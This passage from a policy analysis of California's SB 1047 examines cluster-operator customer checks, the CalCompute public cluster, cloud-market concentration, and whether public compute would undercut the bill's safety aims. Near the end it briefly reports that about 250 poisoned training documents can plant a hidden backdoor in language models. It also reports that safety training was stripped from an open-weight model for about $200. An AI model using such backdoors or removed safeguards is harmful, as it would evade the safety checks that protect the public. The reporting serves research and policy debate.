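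The operator would have had to record each customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number. It would also have had to log the IP addresses the customer connected from, with the date and time of each use. It would have had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request.

The amendments made these duties more precise. The February bill required operators to assess whether a customer intended to *deploy* a covered model. The final text changed this to *train*, which fits better with a check that depends on the amount of training compute. Instead of confirming the customer's information once a year, operators had to confirm it again before each large use by a repeat customer. The final text also let them ask corporate customers for a company contact rather than personal details about a named individual.

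The February version also required operators to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" in an emergency. The final version specified that they had to be able to stop any resources a customer was using to train or run models under the customer's control. It did not mention emergencies or specify when an operator had to use this power.

The August text set separate penalties for operators that broke these rules, of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million in total for related violations. Those are small sums for a company the size of Microsoft.

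The duties on developers changed more. In February, the bill required a developer to determine before training whether it could reasonably rule out that a covered model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could, it would certify this to the state under penalty of perjury and be exempt from most of the other duties. If it couldn't, it would have to put safeguards in place before training. By August, the bill had dropped this determination and required every developer of a covered model to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid causing critical harm.

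These rules had economic effects of their own. The February version exempted "derivative" models (copies or adaptations of an existing model). Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, raised a reasonable antimonopoly objection when it told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the exemption would entrench the largest companies. A startup that built on an incumbent's model would have had no new duties, while one that trained a rival model from scratch might have had many.

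The later cost threshold weakened the economic case considerably. The introduced bill had no minimum cost, and it covered any model whose performance was similar to that of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. As training became more efficient, the rules would have applied to cheaper and cheaper models. The final text set a minimum cost of $100 million for newly trained models, and it covered an adaptation of a covered model only if the adaptation used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Few startups were going to spend either amount.

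Developers were to estimate these costs themselves, and public price schedules would have helped the Attorney General check their estimates. After section 22605 was removed, prices could stay in private contracts.

### Would CalCompute have had to follow the same rules?

The duties on cluster operators applied to "a person that operates a computing cluster". The final text defined "person" as a list of private parties, including individuals, firms, associations, committees and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The February text used the same definition.

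The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too. On that reading, the Department of Technology would not have counted as a "person" if it ran a cluster, so the bill would not have required it to identify its customers or to be able to shut their work down. The price rule, while it was still in the bill, would not have applied to the department either, so the state could have charged startups less than it charged Google.

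The University of California is a less certain case. Its governing board, the Regents, is legally a corporation, and "corporation" is on the list, so a lawyer could argue that the bill would have covered the Regents. It probably would not have, since a public university is hardly an "other nongovernmental organization". No court ruled on the question, because the bill never became law.

Whether the checks applied would also have depended on who ran the cluster. A company hired by the state or the university to operate it would have been a "person" under the bill, so the checks would have applied. The same is true of a nonprofit set up jointly with private universities. But no operator would have had these duties unless its cluster was large enough to meet the bill's definition.

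Using CalCompute would not have exempted a developer from the bill's safety rules. The bill defined a developer as a "person" that trains a covered model, so a startup that trained one on CalCompute would have had the same duties as a startup using Amazon. Free computing time would not have kept a model under the $100 million threshold, because the bill counted computing at market prices rather than what the developer paid. Universities might have been treated differently from one another, since Stanford, a private university, was clearly a "person", while Berkeley, a campus of the University of California, probably was not.

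The drafters may have assumed that the state would be careful with its own machines. In place of the customer checks, the February version required the consultants to design a process for evaluating uses of CalCompute and their "potential downstream impact", including how to reduce any resulting harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff singled this out as one of two important considerations for the plan. The August version required the consortium to recommend a process for choosing users and projects, but it no longer explicitly mentioned downstream harm. The bill that reached Newsom therefore probably did not require a public cluster to check its customers, and it had only a general aim of "safe" AI in place of the earlier review.

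This gap would have been easy to fix. The consortium could have recommended that CalCompute make the same checks as private operators, or the legislature could have added public bodies to the definition. Still, the gap is odd in a bill that treated access to large amounts of compute as worth monitoring.

### What was left of the case against monopoly

The introduced bill had one more provision about market power. It would have created a Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, mainly to oversee safety, but the division would also have had to monitor "the functioning of markets for artificial intelligence models". This duty would not have given it power to act against a dominant company, but it would have made part of the state government responsible for noticing one.

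The final text had no such division and gave nobody else the task. GovOps would have written the regulations on thresholds and audits, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The bill reserved seats on that board for experts in weapons, cybersecurity, AI safety and AI research, and for representatives of industry and the open-source community, but none for an expert on competition. The final text also removed the references to "dominant cloud providers" and their prices from the study of the cloud market.

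The bill included more of the argument about access. Both versions opened with the same statement that the state should help make compute available to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies. The August text repeated this aim in the CalCompute clause and kept the requirement of public ownership. A cluster that met those terms could have been a real public option. But neither version's opening findings mentioned monopoly or concentration, and the industry had little reason to fear the economic provision that remained. In April, Chamber of Progress had commended the inclusion of CalCompute while opposing the bill.

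The bill kept most of what ESCA Action had asked for on access, at least as a plan, but almost nothing that would have restrained a dominant company. If Newsom had signed it, Amazon would have had to identify any customer who rented enough chips to train a covered model, but it could still have negotiated a different secret price with each of them.

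## Could a state cluster loosen the hold of the large cloud companies?

A state cluster the size of New York's would be much too small to take noticeable business from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. But existing public clusters have helped researchers and some startups, so the economic case is fairly strong for some of the advocates' promises and weak for others.

### Who owns the cloud and the chips

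Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63 percent of the $107 billion that businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61 percent two years earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). A year later, quarterly spending had reached $168 billion. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported Synergy's new shares for the three companies as 26, 19 and 16 percent, a total of 61 percent.

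The total has hardly changed, but there has been some competition. Amazon lost three percentage points in a year and Google gained three. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in about two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By late 2026, CoreWeave and Anthropic each had about 2 percent of the market, and SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI, had 3 percent. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

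Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. In the 2026 figures, the three leaders contribute 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293, and all the other companies together add less than 100, so the world cloud market scores below 1,400. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. A narrower market, such as large clusters of AI chips for rent in the United States, might well score higher than the world cloud market.

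Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated, and the trend is clearer. The research institute Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the rated speed of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of Google's capacity comes from chips it designed. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia, whose four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, Epoch AI notes. A state government would be a very small customer next to them.

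### Landlords, investors and rivals

Two of the leading AI developers own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic.

Google is a direct competitor too, because its subsidiary Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic was renting much of its compute from Google, whose own AI lab probably had more compute than Anthropic did.

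A cloud company in that position could favour its own models, or those of a developer it partly owns, which ESCA Action complained about in 2024. These figures show a motive and an opportunity, but not that anyone was overcharged. The largest developers have also become less dependent on any one supplier. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips outright in 2026, Epoch AI reports, and SpaceX now rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A ten-person startup can't play suppliers off against each other the way a developer spending billions can.

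### What New York's money would buy

In the CalMatters essay, Foster's first example of public compute was New York's Empire AI, then a $400 million programme. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is about a thousand times Empire AI's budget.

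The gap has since widened. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put Amazon's plans for 2026 at about $220 billion, Alphabet's at up to $205 billion, Microsoft's at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion. Empire AI has also grown, to just over $500 million, but spread over ten years that is about $50 million a year.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to New York. The companies' capital spending also pays for Amazon's warehouses and for data centres that serve customers worldwide, while Empire AI serves researchers in one state. Even if only a tenth of the 2025 spending were comparable, the ratio would be about a hundred to one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, a thousand times Empire AI's yearly average.

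One percent of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.7 billion, a rate of nearly $7 billion a year. To reach even that share by selling compute at market prices, CalCompute would need annual revenue of more than thirteen times Empire AI's entire ten-year budget.

### Public clusters so far

Governments and universities have nevertheless built or assembled a fair amount of public compute. The four programmes below are the closest comparisons for CalCompute.

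| Programme | Resources | Main users | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI, New York | Over $500 million in public and private money; a $40 million machine since August 2026 | Researchers at ten member institutions | Over 130 projects on the first machine; over 300 queued for the second |
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, US | Computing, data and tools from federal agencies and over 25 private-sector partners | Researchers, teachers and students nationwide | Over 800 research projects since 2024 |
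| AI Research Resource (AIRR), UK | £250 million at first, mainly for two supercomputers | Universities, public bodies and companies | About 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users on the larger machine in its first year |
| CENIC AIR, California | 1,044 GPUs and 14,604 processor cores in March 2026 | Public universities and community colleges | Hardware at more than 20 campuses |

Empire AI started with a small machine, Alpha, which had 96 processors for training AI, according to a researcher's opinion article in Empire Report New York, *Empire AI is Essential Lifeline for Academic Research*. Empire AI announced that within a year Alpha was running at maximum capacity, with 85 approved projects and more than 250 researchers. Governor Hochul's office (2026) reported in *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* that its successor, Beta, has eleven times the training capacity. That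 is roughly the capacity of a thousand of Alpha's processors. A larger permanent facility at the University at Buffalo is due by the end of 2027.

The NAIRR pilot works differently, because it mostly shares machines that other organizations already own. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is setting up a permanent operations centre for it, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. In August 2026 NSF also announced $100 million for up to ten state and regional hubs, which will pay for coordination, technical staff and training. The University of Colorado Boulder told its prospective applicants that hub members must fund all new computing resources themselves, so a California hub would still need another source of money for chips.

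California already has a public network for AI computing, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center runs with CENIC, the nonprofit that connects the state's schools and universities to the internet. According to *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms* (Bruch, 2026), each college buys and houses its own machines, while CENIC and the San Diego center handle operations, security and support. A community college can therefore own a few GPUs without hiring a team to run them. Only 14 of California's more than 400 accredited colleges and universities are research-intensive institutions that could plausibly afford such a team.

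Britain has the most thorough evidence on results. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated the first phase of the AIRR for the British government and judged it a success. Forty-three universities had used it for 414 projects, and around two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. That figure is probably generous, since users have a reason to speak well of a machine they get for free. A companion study put the return on Britain's public spending on AI compute at six pounds for every pound spent.

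New York has a similar but weaker estimate. HR&A Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025) projected that Empire AI could add $266 million a year in research productivity, which Empire AI presented as a return of more than five to one over ten years. But most of that return comes from assuming that widespread use of Empire AI's tools could effectively double research productivity in key sectors of the state's economy, which would be an enormous effect.

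### Competing with the largest developers

CalCompute would make almost no difference to competition among developers of the most powerful models. Even if every GPU in CENIC AIR were as fast as an H100, OpenAI would have had about 1,700 times as much compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI uses roughly half of its compute to serve customers, so a challenger could manage with less, but a thousandth would be too little.

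National governments with much more money have the same problem. Britain has pledged over £1 billion to expand the AIRR to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030, but OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold in just the two years to the end of 2025. In June 2026, Britain gave £60 million to AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) described the funding as a recognition that the country could not compete with big tech on money and compute.

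### Room for smaller startups

The outlook is better for startups that aren't trying to be the next OpenAI. The British government's Sovereign AI fund invests in startups and also gives them time on Isambard-AI, the larger of the two AIRR machines. Each startup can receive up to a million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is enough to run 114 GPUs continuously for a year.

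One of these companies, Prima Mente, used its allocation to train a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for research into Alzheimer's disease. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* adds that British public compute was critical because the project used sensitive patient data from the National Health Service. CalCompute's advocates said little about this argument for public ownership, but it is a good one. A hospital that would not send its records to a commercial cloud may be willing to put them on a public machine.

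Far more startups want this help than can get it. In three months, the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). If California had $50 million a year, as New York does, and each GPU hour cost the state $2, it could supply 25 million hours a year. That would be enough for 25 companies at the British maximum if researchers got nothing. Those companies might not be able to build their products without the cluster, but California's other startups would keep renting from the same providers.

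Somebody would also have to choose the 25. Sovereign AI works like a venture capital fund, picking companies it thinks will grow. That is reasonable for a fund, but it differs from a public option like the post office, which serves anyone who can buy a stamp.

### Academic and public-interest research

The case for helping researchers is the strongest of the four, partly because many useful projects are small. The University of Bristol describes several projects run on Isambard-AI. In one, a University of Manchester team adapted an existing weather model to map air pollution across Britain, using eight GPUs for two days, or 384 GPU hours. A project comparing financial forecasting models used 50,000 GPU hours. Researchers at University College London, who are building language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish from scratch, have used more than half a million.

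CENIC AIR's 1,044 GPUs could supply at most about 9 million GPU-hours a year. That would cover about 18 projects as large as the one on British languages, or nearly 24,000 the size of the pollution map. In practice it would cover fewer, because no cluster is busy every hour and some of the chips may be slower. Still, a cluster that is tiny compared with Google's could support a large share of a state's academic work.

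These projects also address the neglect the advocates complained about, since few companies would train a language model for speakers of Cornish. Public compute helped researchers study the companies' own technology as well. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used Isambard-AI to show that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden vulnerability in language models of very different sizes.

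Researchers lack more than chips. Brookings argued in its writing on the NAIRR that wider access to computing would have to come with substantial investment in AI skills, and that no likely research resource could by itself close the gap in who enters the field. A state that spent its whole budget on hardware would mostly help the universities that already know how to use it.

### Bargaining power over private prices

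CalCompute could push down the cloud companies' prices only if it had room for their customers. Alpha was full within a year, Beta had a queue of over 300 projects when it opened, and every call for access to Isambard-AI has attracted more requests than the machine could meet. Amazon would have no reason to offer a discount to a startup that threatened to move to a cluster with a long waiting list.

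A cluster with spare capacity would be expensive and politically awkward, because the state would be paying for idle chips while researchers asked to use them. It might also have little effect while demand is growing so fast. Cloud spending rose by 55 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so a provider that loses a customer can probably find another.

Public compute can still help the government bargain for itself, as Sitaraman and Pascal argued, and California's colleges may soon test this. The University of California announced a new agreement with OpenAI in November 2026 while also considering its own data centres and alternatives to ChatGPT, inewsource reported. The university's previous contract set a minimum price of $10 per user per month. The community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, which they say would cost a fraction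 of what commercial products cost.

At the university's old price, ChatGPT for all 2.2 million community college students would cost $264 million a year. That figure isn't directly comparable to the $21 million, because the colleges could probably negotiate a discount, many students might never use the service, and $21 million may not cover the cost of running a network that size. But the difference is so large that the colleges could build something considerably worse than ChatGPT and still credibly refuse a bad offer.

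### Does the money go to the same companies?

The best-known objection to public compute comes from people who agree with ESCA Action about monopoly. In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organisations critical of the technology industry, urged the federal task force designing the NAIRR not to recommend shared computing infrastructure. They argued that the government would have to license the infrastructure from the large technology companies, so a programme meant to "democratize" AI would pay those companies to expand and make them harder for regulators and the public to restrain.

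They also pointed out that cloud companies supply the software environments researchers work in as well as the computing power. A scientist who learns on Amazon's system may stay with Amazon, so free computing time can be a way to recruit customers.

The NAIRR pilot depends heavily on private partners, which supports much of this worry. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of AI Now, was still sceptical when the pilot began, in an interview for Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). But the organisations went too far in 2021 when they wrote that there was "no scenario" in the short or medium term in which institutions meaningfully separate from the large platforms could build and maintain computing at the necessary scale. The University of Bristol now runs Isambard-AI, New York's consortium has built Beta, and California's campuses own the machines in CENIC AIR.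 None of these systems can match Google's computing capacity, but they are large enough for a great deal of research.

Supporters of full public ownership, such as Foster and ESCA Action, make this reply. Ownership does keep Amazon out of the transaction, but a public buyer still depends on chipmakers, as Beta's Nvidia chips show. Britain's other AIRR machine, Dawn, uses 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*, so a public buyer can choose a supplier other than Nvidia, though it has few to choose from.

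Beta cost $40 million, which is very little to Nvidia. A programme of that size is too small to entrench the chipmakers, just as it is too small to weaken the cloud companies. The objection gets stronger as the programme grows, and it would be serious for a cluster large enough to affect private prices.

Public ownership also leaves open who should control the machines. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for studying how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to let users help change the rules and to match what people take with what they contribute. CENIC AIR does fairly well on contributions, because the colleges that use it also buy hardware for it. Matching use with contributions would be harder if CalCompute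 lent chips to startups, since a company could make money using the machines and leave without contributing. The British fund avoids this problem by investing in the companies it supplies.

### Hardware that ages

AI chips become outdated quickly. John Etchemendy, then a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, told Science magazine in 2021 that building a government supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. He wanted a national research cloud but thought commercial providers should run it. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society quoted the remark as evidence that the plan amounted to a subsidy for those providers.

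Britain's experience partly supports Etchemendy. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI fell from eleventh among the world's most powerful supercomputers in November 2025 to fifteenth a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. But the machines did not become slower. A pollution map that needed eight GPUs for two days in 2025 will still need about the same in 2028, and faster chips elsewhere will not affect the researchers' work.

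Renting doesn't avoid the cost of replacing chips, because cloud companies pass it on to their customers. Ownership changes who has to raise the money and when. If California spent $400 million on a cluster and replaced it every five years at the same price, it would need an average of $80 million a year for replacement, before paying for staff and electricity. Legislatures prefer opening new facilities to replacing old ones. A public cluster with one large grant and no regular budget would probably do well for three or four years and then slowly lose its users.

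### Rules instead of machines

Legislators who want to restrain Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more direct tools than competing with them. Narechania and Sitaraman discussed several, each for a different part of the problem.

Antitrust enforcement can block a merger or punish a company that uses its power to exclude rivals. It acts on the large companies directly and doesn't require the public to buy chips. But cases take years, and enforcers usually have to prove harm from particular conduct. The companies would also have a decent defence, since they could point to Amazon's falling share of the cloud market and CoreWeave's rapid growth.

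Separating business lines would go further. A law could bar a company that rents out compute from owning AI developers or selling its own models, which would remove the motive to favour an affiliate. Such a law would also be very disruptive. Google would have to give up either Google DeepMind or its cloud business. Anthropic and SpaceX, which both sell models and now appear in the cloud rankings, might also have to choose between the two businesses. Developers could lose investors who had been funding their expansion. One state seems unlikely to impose this on companies that operate worldwide.

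A non-discrimination rule, like the one in the first version of SB 1047, is milder because it would let a company keep both businesses. The rule can cover every customer of a large provider, while a public cluster helps only the people it has room for. But the rule doesn't help people who can't afford the published price.

These rules would therefore do more than CalCompute about unfair treatment of rivals, while CalCompute would better support work that nobody will pay for. The two are compatible, and ESCA Action's later agenda included both. But if California could have kept only one to address corporate power, the better choice would have been the price rule, which was removed from Wiener's bill before it reached the governor.

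### Is more compute what the public needs?

The podcast Computer Says Maybe introduced its 2024 interview with Olle by asking whether more compute is "really what we want right now". It's a fair question to ask someone who believes that AI companies have too much power, since a public cluster would produce more AI and might do nothing to limit that power.

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society had already answered this question in detail, and their answer was no. They argued that calling for more compute accepts the companies' view that good AI research means larger models trained on more data. Much of the work that has exposed the harms of AI, they said, came from lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community organisations, who needed salaries more than computing power. They proposed spending the money on scholarships and on research institutes for neglected subjects. They also raised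 concerns about the energy that large models use, and argued that democratic control should include deciding whether to develop some systems at all, which a grant of GPU hours does not allow anyone to do.

But many of these scholars now want compute as well. Technopolis, another consultancy working for the British government, found that over five years of academic publications, references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 percent, according to Salmon. This suggests that the old division between people who study AI's effects and people who need computers is breaking down, although references measure interest rather than computing time.

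Technopolis's estimate of total demand is less convincing. It put British demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even 33 billion hours would require about 3.8 million H100s running around the clock. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so Britain would need nearly a fifth of it, which seems far too high. A state that planned a cluster from estimates like these could easily build one that doesn't match actual demand.

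Waiting lists are better evidence, because they come from people with real projects. But most of these users pay little or nothing, so the lists show only that people want computing at that price. California could learn more by giving researchers a budget and letting them choose between chips, staff and data. But unless the state had already built a cluster where they could spend the money, those who chose chips could spend it at Amazon, which ESCA Action wanted to avoid.

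## Would wider access to compute have worked against the bill's safety aim?

SB 1047 treated a very large amount of compute as a sign of danger and placed safety duties on the developers that used it. The bill also proposed a public cluster to give more people access to compute, so on the face of it, California would have been subsidising the same hazard it regulated.

### Why more access could mean more danger

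*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the most forceful case for keeping compute in few hands, though it does not discuss CalCompute. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation concerned with the risk that AI causes human extinction. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so a government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run could probably find it.

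Once the model has been trained, a handful of GPUs can run it, and anyone with the file can copy it. A government would have to watch a huge number of small machines, and it could never prove to other governments that every copy was gone. Barnett concludes that the time to prevent harm is before training, while the hardware is still easy to locate. Chips that have spread widely may be impossible to collect.

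The number of developers also affects the risk. Suppose every organisation able to train such a model had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With five organisations, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 5 percent. With fifty, it is nearly 40 percent. The 1 percent is invented, but the risk grows with the number of developers for any figure above zero. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar possibility, that each additional developer at the frontier brings its own safety and security risks. It also gives the counterargument that several groups working in parallel may find good safety methods sooner and share them.

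All this counts against CalCompute only if people could use the cluster to build something dangerous. For models trained from scratch, that can largely be worked out with arithmetic.

### How many chips a covered model takes

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip when Wiener introduced the bill, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. In a large training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so it is reasonable to assume that each reaches 40 percent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

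A cluster of 1,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would take about eight years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Nobody would start a training run that long, because the model would be obsolete well before it was finished. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. The bill's definition of a "computing cluster" requires a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which is equivalent to 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 each.

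Newer chips change these numbers a great deal. The speed of Nvidia's current chip, Rubin, depends on how precisely it stores each number. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the precision, for example from 16 bits to 8, doubles the speed. Rubin gains more than that from the step down to 8 bits. The table uses Nvidia's published training speeds and keeps the 40 percent assumption.

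| Chip and number format | Operations per second | Time for 1,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Chips in a "computing cluster" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 class, 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 8 years | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 2 years | 8,000 | 25,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 5½ months | 1,800 | 5,700 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 × 10^15 | 12 weeks | 900 | 2,900 |

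The figures in the lower rows are probably optimistic, because training runs often mix number formats and a chip is harder to keep busy when it works faster. But the first Rubin row is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI reports that AI developers now commonly use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

The table also shows a gap in the bill's drafting. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set the cluster threshold in "integer or floating-point operations per second" without naming a number format. A literal reading of "theoretical maximum" would count the fastest format usable for training. In 2024 the threshold covered only enormous facilities, but under that reading fewer than 3,000 of today's chips would meet it.

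### Which sizes of CalCompute would have mattered

Wiener never specified the size of CalCompute, so the best guide is what other public bodies have built or planned. The public network that California's colleges share had 1,044 GPUs in March 2026. Even if all of them were as fast as an H100 and sat in one building, training a covered model on them would take more than seven years. New York's second machine, Beta, is about as large. A CalCompute of that size, with chips from 2024, would not have conflicted with the bill's rules on large training runs.

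With a bigger budget, CalCompute could have worked against the bill's safety aim by helping someone train a covered model. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a budget like Empire AI's original $400 million would buy about 15,000 of them if California spent nothing on buildings, networking, electricity or staff. Those chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about six months. If only half the money went on chips, the run would take about a year, and nobody else could use the machine during that time.

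At national scale the conflict is plain. Japan plans a cluster of 27,500 Rubin chips for industrial AI, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in less than four weeks even with 16-bit numbers. If California built something similar and lent it out a month at a time, a dozen groups a year could train models above the bill's threshold. (The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. It could do the same amount of training in about two days.)

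By late 2026, though, about 2,000 Nvidia Rubin chips using 8-bit arithmetic could train a covered model in about three months. That is a modest purchase for a state, so a small number of chips is no longer very reassuring.

The need to share a public cluster is a better safeguard against very large training runs than the cluster's limited size. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s takes about 69 million chip-hours, 69 times the most that Britain's Sovereign AI fund would give one startup. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would use up nearly three years of a $50 million annual budget, which no sensible manager would approve. As long as many users compete for time on the cluster, that competition partly serves the purpose of a safety rule.

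### Open-weight models and small clusters

Anyone who wants a powerful model can download one instead of training it, because developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters. Barnett notes that the largest of these parameter files are about one terabyte. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four chips can hold such a model, and a cluster of 1,000 chips could hold 250 copies.

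Changing a model takes more work than running it, but far less than training it. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models with a single GPU and about $200. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, warns that open weights let people who could never build a model adapt one for harmful purposes without oversight. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

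This worry has grown as models have improved. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards work best when the company controls the machine running the model. If an open-weight model became as capable, someone running it on a public cluster could switch its safeguards off.

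Smaller models are also catching up. In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) examined test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated how much computing someone would need to repeat past cases of disinformation, fraud and similar digital abuse with small models, and found that consumer hardware would be enough for nearly all of them. Puri concedes that high test scores may overstate what these models can do, and that nobody has fully shown that models this small would succeed at every campaign.

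So a cluster far too small to train a covered model can still be large enough to be used for harm. But Puri's finding also weakens the case against CalCompute, because someone who can run a fraud from a good laptop has no reason to apply to a state programme, give a name and join a queue. A public cluster adds danger only if a project is too big for cheap hardware and the person behind it would struggle to rent the chips elsewhere. Running hundreds of copies of a capable model for months might qualify, as might retraining a very large open-weight model on specialised material. Such projects are a much smaller set than "access to compute" suggests, though some could do serious harm.

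### The falling price of a given capability

Another weakness of the 10^26 threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. They improve the training methods, clean up the data, or train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold each year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Barnett's institute, MIRI, gives a higher estimate.

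Even the slow estimates of how quickly compute needs fall matter for a public cluster. In 90 days, 1,000 H100-class chips can do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/32 of the bill's threshold. If compute needs halve every year, that cluster could train a model as capable as a covered model of 2024 after five years. At Epoch AI's best guess it would take eighteen months, and at MIRI's figure about ten months. These times assume that California does not buy faster chips.

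Epoch AI gives good reasons to doubt the faster estimates. It points out that they rest on few data points and that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one experiment it discusses, switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sixfold in very small runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. If most progress is like that, a small cluster gains less from it than the averages imply. Training a small model on the output of a strong one also requires somebody to have built the strong one first.

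Research on small clusters may also help lower the cost of training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 training improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Academics using CalCompute would therefore probably make some discoveries that lower the cost of training for everyone, including people the state would never admit to its cluster. However, the same is true of computer science departments in general, and few people would consider that a reason to close them.

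The danger of offering a cheaper route to an old capability depends on the capability. Epoch AI reports that frontier developers have been increasing their training compute fivefold each year. If the largest runs of early 2024 used about 10^25 FLOP, the largest of late 2026 would use close to 10^27 at that rate, and a CalCompute user who managed 10^26 would be well behind. Sastry and colleagues suggest that society could use the strongest systems to defend itself against weaker ones that it can no longer control. That could work for software flaws, which a defender can find and fix first. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one remains dangerous after a better model appears.

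The bill only partly addressed this problem. From 2027, the state could have lowered the amount of compute that made a model "covered", but the $100 million minimum training cost for newly trained models would have stayed, rising only with inflation. A startup that reached the same dangerous capability for $5 million would have been exempt from the developer duties, whether it used CalCompute or Amazon. Leaving CalCompute out of the bill would not have fixed this fault in the safety rules.

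### Researchers who don't work for the companies

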